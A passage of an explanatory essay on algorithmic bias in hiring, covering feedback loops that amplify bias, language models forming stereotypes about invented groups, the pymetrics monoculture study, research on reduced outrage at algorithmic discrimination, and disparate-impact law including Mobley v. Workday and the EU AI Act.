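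A model that always chooses the most likely answer can have a large δ, as happened with the engineers who all became "he". If two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable pictures of female health workers are labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor", the model labels every new picture "nurse". Suppose the set starts with 900 pictures, 600 of them labelled "nurse", and the model labels and adds 100 more in each of three rounds. The share labelled "nurse" then rises from 67% to 75%. If the model instead sampled labels in proportion to their probabilities, the share would stay near 67%.

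The experiments broadly fit this theory. Feedback significantly amplified gender bias on imSitu, the image dataset on which Zhao and colleagues had found that models exaggerated how often the person cooking was a woman. Bias remained stable in a simpler image task with uneven classes. Language models produced more toxic and repetitive text, but the increase was much smaller when they sampled their words than when they searched for the most likely text. Taori and Hashimoto made the models that searched more stable by overfitting them to their training data, because, as Nakkiran and Bansal had found, networks that memorise their data can behave like samplers.

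Stability here means staying close to the original human labels, which may be prejudiced. The theory also assumes that the model affects only the labels, not which cases enter the data. That assumption is reasonable for photographs that people would have posted anyway, but not for police patrols or loans, where a prediction determines which outcomes anyone sees.

### Hiring from invented groups

A language model can also learn from its own decisions without retraining, if its earlier decisions and their results remain in the prompt. Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, tested this with invented groups, so the models couldn't have learned stereotypes about them from the web.

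Each model acted as a hiring consultant in a fictional city with residents from four villages, Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it was shown a job opening and one applicant from each village, chose one of them, and was told whether that person was a good fit. It earned a point for each good fit. The 20 jobs ranged from lawyer and doctor to childcare aide and janitor. Every applicant had the same chance of being a good fit, 90% in the main version.

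The models soon began reserving certain kinds of job for certain villages. On a scale where 2 means each group works only in its own kind of job, people playing the same game had scored 0.84. The language models scored about 65% higher on average, and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 1.83. Newer and larger models generally segregated the groups more.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration. If the first Tufa lawyer succeeds, trying an Aima lawyer offers the model no obvious gain in points, so it never learns that Aimas are equally good. Since every applicant has a 90% chance of success, a consultant who hires only Tufa lawyers earns as many points on average as one who hires at random.

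The researchers tried several remedies:

- Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, sometimes helped a little.
- Lowering the chance of success to 10% brought GPT-4o's choices close to random, because most first hires failed and it had to try other groups. With more realistic chances, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, its score rose again to 0.82, or 0.60 if it reasoned before answering.
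- In a similar task about placing refugees in Canadian cities, information about each person's age and education reduced segregation by an average of 0.70 points. Hair colour and the shape of a tattoo reduced it by 0.42.
- A bonus for variety worked best. It was worth 1 point for the first hire from a group in a type of job, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. Almost every model then segregated the groups less than random choice would have, although Gemini remained biased.

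The success of the bonus fits the explanation but isn't strong evidence for it, because the bonus directly rewards the result the researchers wanted. If groups really differ in how often they succeed, for example because of unequal education, such a bonus can also lower the number of good hires.

The game makes stereotyping unusually easy. In the main version, a model's only information about an applicant was their village, and it received the result immediately. A real recruiter has a CV to read and may wait a year to find out whether a new employee is good at the job. The study still shows that removing old stereotypes from a model isn't always enough, because it can form new ones while it works.

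### The four-fifths rule and pymetrics

Even a model whose bias never grows can do more harm as more institutions adopt it. Suppose each of five employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 1 good applicant in 3,000 is rejected by all five. If they share a model, 1 in 5 is rejected by all five, because the wrongful rejections, though no more numerous, all fall on the same people.

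The best data on this come from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from 2018 to 2022. The games measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. A model turns the results into a score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation.

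To train a model for a position, pymetrics used at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role as positive examples and random people from its database as negative examples. The label therefore reflected whether someone played like current staff more than whether they would do the job well. If an employer had hired few people from some group, the model could in principle learn to favor a style of play that was less common in that group. pymetrics tried to remove group differences from each model before using it.

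American regulators look for such differences with the four-fifths rule. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, and a ratio below 0.8 may lead to an investigation if the difference is also statistically significant:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ), which must be at least 1.96

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. Suppose an employer selects 30 of 50 white applicants and 18 of 40 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but z is only 1.4, so the difference could be due to chance. If there were ten times as many applicants and the rates stayed the same, z would be 4.5. Regulators call failing the test adverse impact. It doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the selection method may still be job-related.

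Researchers at pymetrics had earlier combined all the company's recommendations and found no problem. Bommasani and colleagues also found none when they combined the recommendations in their data, with a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants. They then tested each position separately, as is done for a single employer's jobs under US guidelines.

| Group | Recommended overall | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correcting for multiple tests |
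|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction is necessary because testing hundreds of positions will produce some large differences by chance. The method used, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. After the correction, 82 positions remained flagged for Black applicants, and about four of these might be false alarms. The 82 positions were popular and received 26% of all applications from Black people.

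The combined figures hid this because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs but not for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each. If the tool recommends 60 Black and 50 white people for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 45 white people for finance, the ratio of Black to white recommendation rates is 0.95 overall but 0.67 for finance. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software appears to allow vendors to combine data from many employers in this way.

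If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been selected at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward. The study has no data on how the same employers chose people before they used pymetrics, so it doesn't show that these tools increase racial bias, although Stanford HAI describes it that way.

About 60% of applicants did not give their race. Bommasani and colleagues think this means their results are underestimates, since they had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 people gave it. They are probably right about the number of affected positions and applicants, but the percentage affected could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't. They also had no measure of job performance, so they can't tell whether the models rejected people who would have done well, or whether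 a fairer model would have chosen equally good staff.

### Rejection everywhere

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation for any of them, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If each position had rejected that share independently, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The actual figures were also significantly higher than a more careful baseline that Bommasani and colleagues used, which accounts for each position's own rejection rate.

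Some of the overlap was automatic. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company. More often, different models relied on the same game results, because pymetrics kept an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could have those results used in every application for most of a year.

But applicants also differ in ability, and separate employers would tend to reject the same weak candidates. To check whether rejections overlap without a shared vendor, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there closely matched the independent baseline. But Kline and colleagues had deliberately made their applicants equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. One would expect less overlap among applicants of equal quality, whatever method the employers used. Without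 a measure of quality for the pymetrics applicants, it is hard to say how much of their extra rejection came from employers sharing a vendor.

The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to models connected to their actual applications through other applicants, it took 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only means that a human recruiter may read the application.

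Language models could extend this problem beyond a single vendor. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested models from ten providers on multiple-choice hiring questions and found that they shared many biases. The share of people whom every model would exclude ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%, depending on the demographic group. Those figures come from test questions, and real employers may use the answers differently. Still, if different providers' models have similar biases, an employer that switches providers may keep rejecting many of the same people.

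## Evidence on whether an algorithm makes discrimination easier to accept

According to the legitimation argument, people rejected by a biased model are less likely to complain, appeal or sue, or to succeed if they do, because a score looks more neutral than a person's judgment. Psychologists have tested parts of this argument by describing the same unfair decisions to different people, telling some that a person made them and others that an algorithm did. The algorithm usually looks less prejudiced, but it is less clear that this protects the institution using it.

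### How observers react to the same disparity

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021) that people were less likely to see a gender or racial disparity as biased when it came from an algorithm. They argue that this is because people expect an algorithm to ignore individual characteristics and apply the same rules to everyone. Members of stigmatised groups reacted the same way as the general population.

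This belief made participants more likely to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against possible discrimination. This may be because someone who is sure a procedure was fair concludes that the group itself must explain the difference in results.

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies with nearly 4,000 participants. Several used a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first screening of applications, where either a human resources specialist or an algorithm gave women lower ratings. The table shows average answers from three of the studies, on scales from 0 to 100.

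| What participants rated | Human | Algorithm | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How discriminatory the decisions were | 89 | 80 | 0.41 |
| How objective the decision-maker was | 25 | 51 | 1.04 |
| How far prejudice was the motive | 72 | 54 | 0.69 |
| Their own outrage at the discrimination | 73 | 61 | 0.42 |
| The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 67 | 49 | 0.61 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.42 means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the human would be more outraged about 62% of the time. People who read about the algorithm were less outraged on average, but most were still angry.

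The result for outrage was not significant among the first 240 participants (p = 0.098), so the researchers increased the sample to about 800. Adding participants after seeing a result makes a false positive more likely. But five further experiments also found less outrage at algorithms, with effects from 0.26 to 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest and most representative sample, 1,503 people in Britain, so the typical effect may be nearer the low end of that range.

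Bigman and colleagues think people are less outraged by discrimination from an algorithm than from a human because they don't believe an algorithm dislikes women. To test this, they told some participants that the algorithm's programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly. Outrage in this group was 5.83 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as for a human (5.85). It was 5.52 among participants told nothing about the programmers and 4.96 among those told the company treated women well. These results support the explanation, but in another study, describing the algorithm as humanlike made people think it more prejudiced without changing their outrage.

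Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain the gap in outrage between human and algorithmic discrimination. Among 155 technology workers in Norway, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

### Does the institution benefit?

An institution would benefit most from using an algorithm if people also blamed the institution less for discrimination. In one of the studies, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at a company before and after participants learned of the discrimination. Outrage rose from 24 to 65 when the company used an algorithm and from 11 to 60 when it used a human specialist. It started higher for the algorithm because many people already dislike automated hiring. The increase was smaller with the algorithm, but the company that used it did not end up facing less outrage, and the difference between the final levels was small enough to be due to chance.

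The Norwegian workers also gave similar answers about whether the company should apologise, review its hiring and try to recruit more women, regardless of whether an algorithm or a person had discriminated. Participants in another study, who judged two discriminating companies side by side, were slightly less harsh on the one that had used an algorithm (54 against 60). But a company whose algorithm had improved gender equality also got less credit than one whose employee had done so.

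The result on liability may be less useful to an institution facing a lawsuit than it looks, because the participants, all of them men, had just read that this kind of claim requires proof of intentional prejudice. If they doubted that software can have such an intention, a lower rating was a reasonable reading of the law. The study didn't ask about disparate impact, the kind of claim that requires no intent.

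### When people see more bias in an algorithm

People can also find bias easier to see in an algorithm than in themselves. *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Çeliktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) reports nine experiments in which participants rated Uber drivers or Airbnb listings. According to Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, participants saw relevant details, such as star ratings, along with a photograph or name that suggested the person's race, age or sex. They later saw a summary of either their own ratings or those of an algorithm trained on their ratings, and judged how much race, age or sex had influenced the results.

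Participants saw more bias in ratings attributed to an algorithm than in their own, even when the algorithm's supposed ratings were actually theirs. In the last experiment, they were more likely to correct ratings they thought an algorithm had produced, and the corrections reduced the bias. People can judge an algorithm only by its results, but they judge themselves by what they remember thinking, and few remember thinking about race.

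This contradicts Bonezzi and Ostinelli less than it seems to, because they compared algorithms with other people. Çeliktutan and colleagues' participants saw as much bias in other participants' decisions as in the algorithm's, and less in their own. They had also been told which bias to look for. A manager who saw a model trained on their own past decisions might therefore recognise a prejudice they would otherwise deny, but somebody would first have to show them the pattern.

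Explaining the history of discrimination is a less reliable remedy. In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) told 716 people about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants. Some participants also read about past injustice in hiring. Separately, the researchers varied whether they explained that algorithms learn from human decisions and can repeat the biases in them.

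Participants generally thought the algorithm was unfair and did not trust it. Reading about past injustice made white participants more critical of the algorithm and participants from racial minorities more favourable to it. Lima and colleagues suggest that reminding people of past human bias can make even a clearly discriminatory algorithm look like the better option. Explaining how algorithms learn had little or no effect, which suggests that teaching the public "bias in, bias out" would not be enough to stop scores from lending authority to old practices.

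*Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) reports, from four experiments and a study of existing data, that members of disadvantaged groups react more negatively when an algorithm seems to sort people into social categories as a human would. Software that openly used race or nationality might therefore give an institution less protection than software that used an obscure proxy.

### Following a biased recommendation

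A score can also give a practice more authority inside the institution if the people who make the final decisions trust it too much. Hiring experiments suggest that they often do. *BiasLab* (2026) describes an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which people without AI help chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. With recommendations from a racially biased system, they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time. According to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, participants copied a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted only extreme bias.

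*Michael is better than Mehmet* reports another experiment, in which participants could edit the scores that a hiring system gave to applicants. They relied about as much on a system biased against one group as on one that made random mistakes. Participants with more positive attitudes towards the group were more likely to notice the bias and correct it. This is a problem for institutions that count on human review, because reviewers who share a model's bias may be less likely to notice it.

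People who follow an algorithm's biased advice might have followed a biased colleague just as readily, so their behavior alone doesn't show that the algorithm made the bias seem more legitimate. To test this, researchers have to give people the same advice and change only its supposed source.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a task unrelated to discrimination. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers chose it 65% of the time.

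The network exaggerated the bias because the answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its predictions had the same bias. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it called every set sad. The earlier theory of the most accurate guess predicts this pattern.

New participants then judged the faces, saw another answer and could change their own. The researchers varied both where that answer really came from and where participants thought it came from.

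| Real source of the answers | What participants were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in their own "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Another person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| Other people | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| Other people | Another person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The last column covers the answers people gave before seeing the other answer for that set, so it measures what they had learned from earlier rounds. Among people who knowingly worked with the AI, the share of "more sad" answers reached 61% by the final block.

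The same human answers were almost three times as persuasive when participants thought they came from an AI. This is probably the best evidence that the label "AI" carries authority of its own. The label had a weaker effect on participants' later judgments, mainly changing how fast their bias grew. Participants may have had good reason to trust a computer to average 12 faces seen for half a second, and they might trust it less to judge a job applicant or a parent.

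In another experiment, people underestimated this influence. Participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right, with the help of algorithms that were accurate, biased or merely noisy. The biased algorithm changed their judgments as much as the accurate one did, but they thought it had influenced them less. The accurate algorithm improved their estimates, so the same tendency to learn from a model can help when the model is right.

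Glickman and Sharot also tested a social judgment. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed white men. Participants were asked to pick the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase. But the researchers did not show anyone equally unbalanced pictures from a human source, so this experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of stereotyped pictures in general. They also don't know how long the change lasts.

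### Accuracy as a legal defence

In court, an institution doesn't have to rely on a vague impression that its score is objective, because it may be able to use the score's accuracy as a defence. American employment law allows applicants to challenge a practice for its disparate impact, which is similar to indirect discrimination in British law. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race and sex among other things, such a case has three stages:

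1. The applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity, often with the help of the four-fifths rule.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it.

Accuracy matters most at the second stage. Employers commonly defend a test by showing that its scores correlate with later job performance, measured by supervisors' ratings, for example. If a model is trained on those ratings, its scores will probably correlate well with them, which is why Barocas and Selbst worried about models that are "too good" to challenge.

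The defence can succeed even if the ratings are prejudiced. Suppose two groups of equal size are equally skilled, and skill varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. Supervisors' ratings contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, and supervisors also take 2 points off everyone in group G. Compare a model that measures skill perfectly with one that measures skill perfectly and then deducts the same 2 points from G:

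| | Measures skill only | Also deducts 2 points from G |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with supervisors' ratings | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Share of G selected, if the employer takes the top 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Share of everyone else selected | 20% | 27% |

The prejudiced model selects members of G at half the rate of everyone else, far below the four-fifths threshold, but it has better evidence of being job-related than the fair model. The applicants would also struggle at the third stage, because if they proposed the fair model as an alternative, the employer could reply that it predicts performance less well.

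Applicants could break this circle with a measure of performance that supervisors don't control, such as sales. Federal guidelines on employee selection also warn that supervisors' ratings may be biased, so a court need not accept a high correlation as proof. But in practice it would mostly be up to the applicants to explain why an accurate model is wrong, and they usually know much less about it than the employer does.

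The rules for age are easier on employers. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, without proving business necessity. This matters for the best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, because the claim that has progressed furthest in that case is about age.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its recommendation system discriminated against applicants by race, age and disability. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Mobley and four others over 40 say the system led to widespread rejections without interviews. Because they are suing the vendor, a single case could cover decisions at many employers.

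On 16 May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other rejected applicants over 40 can ask to join. Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that she treated the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants as a unified policy. Workday had objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice" (quoted in People of Color in Tech, 2026). Workday says the case has no merit and that the ruling relied on allegations, not evidence. It can challenge the grouping again after both sides exchange evidence.

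In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law gives job applicants no right to bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken that view. Judge Lin let the claims continue. The lawyer Heather Bussing concluded that Lin's 6 March order on Workday's motion to dismiss parts of the case had changed little (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*).

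Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists three more rulings from the summer of 2026:

- On 1 June, Law360 reported that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it.
- On 22 June, Lin refused to dismiss the claims under California law. She considered Workday's headquarters in the state a solid enough basis for them. (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) also covered this ruling.)
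- On 6 July, Law360 reported that Workday could not appeal immediately against the ruling on age claims, because an appeal at that stage would not move the case forward.

None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software disadvantaged older applicants or whether its recommendations predict who will do a job well, so the case hasn't yet tested the accuracy defence. It does show that a discrimination claim can get past its early stages even when an algorithm was involved.

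The ruling on privilege supports the legitimation argument more. The plaintiffs cannot see the vendor's test results, which makes discrimination harder to investigate than Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues hoped it would be with algorithms. The plaintiffs may still be able to calculate rejection rates themselves if they obtain the application records.

### American and European rules

The federal government has meanwhile withdrawn from this kind of case. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the Commission had cited its own guidance on assessing hiring software for adverse impact, which has since been deleted.

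An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still bring these claims themselves, as Mobley did. But they have to find lawyers and pay for experts without the agency's help. The order also leaves federal enforcement focused on intentional discrimination, which Bigman and colleagues' participants were less willing to find when an algorithm was responsible.

The European Union relies more on duties that apply before anyone complains. Its AI Act classes systems for recruiting, filtering and evaluating job candidates as high-risk, as *BiasLab* notes. Providers will have to examine their training data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The hiring experiments suggest that appointing a human reviewer will not be enough, because reviewers often follow a biased recommendation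 without noticing anything wrong.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed December 2027 as the latest date for uses such as hiring. There will be no evidence on whether the duties work until they apply.

### The missing field evidence

Nearly all the evidence on whether algorithms make discrimination easier to accept comes from people reading short hypothetical scenarios or doing tasks online. In Bigman and colleagues' scenarios, an audit had already established that women got lower ratings and why. Real applicants rarely know this. If they complain less about an algorithm, it may be because they trust it, or because they don't know it exists or can't tell how it treated anyone else.

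An employer could help test whether mentioning a score affects how many rejected applicants ask for a review. When a recruiter had used a score to reject applicants, the employer would randomly choose which letters mentioned the score and which said only that a recruiter had made the decision. Researchers could then compare the number of review requests from each group. To find out whether complaints fail more often when a score is involved, they would also need reviewers to judge similar cases with and without seeing the score.

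The same design could test the effect of risk scores inside an institution. An agency like the Dutch tax office could hide the score from a random half of its staff with little extra work, since it would only have to leave one number off some files.

Courts will be harder to study because few cases about algorithms reach a final judgment, and parties often settle the ones they expect to lose. Even a large collection of rulings would provide little evidence about the cases that nobody brought because a score had made the decision look fair.
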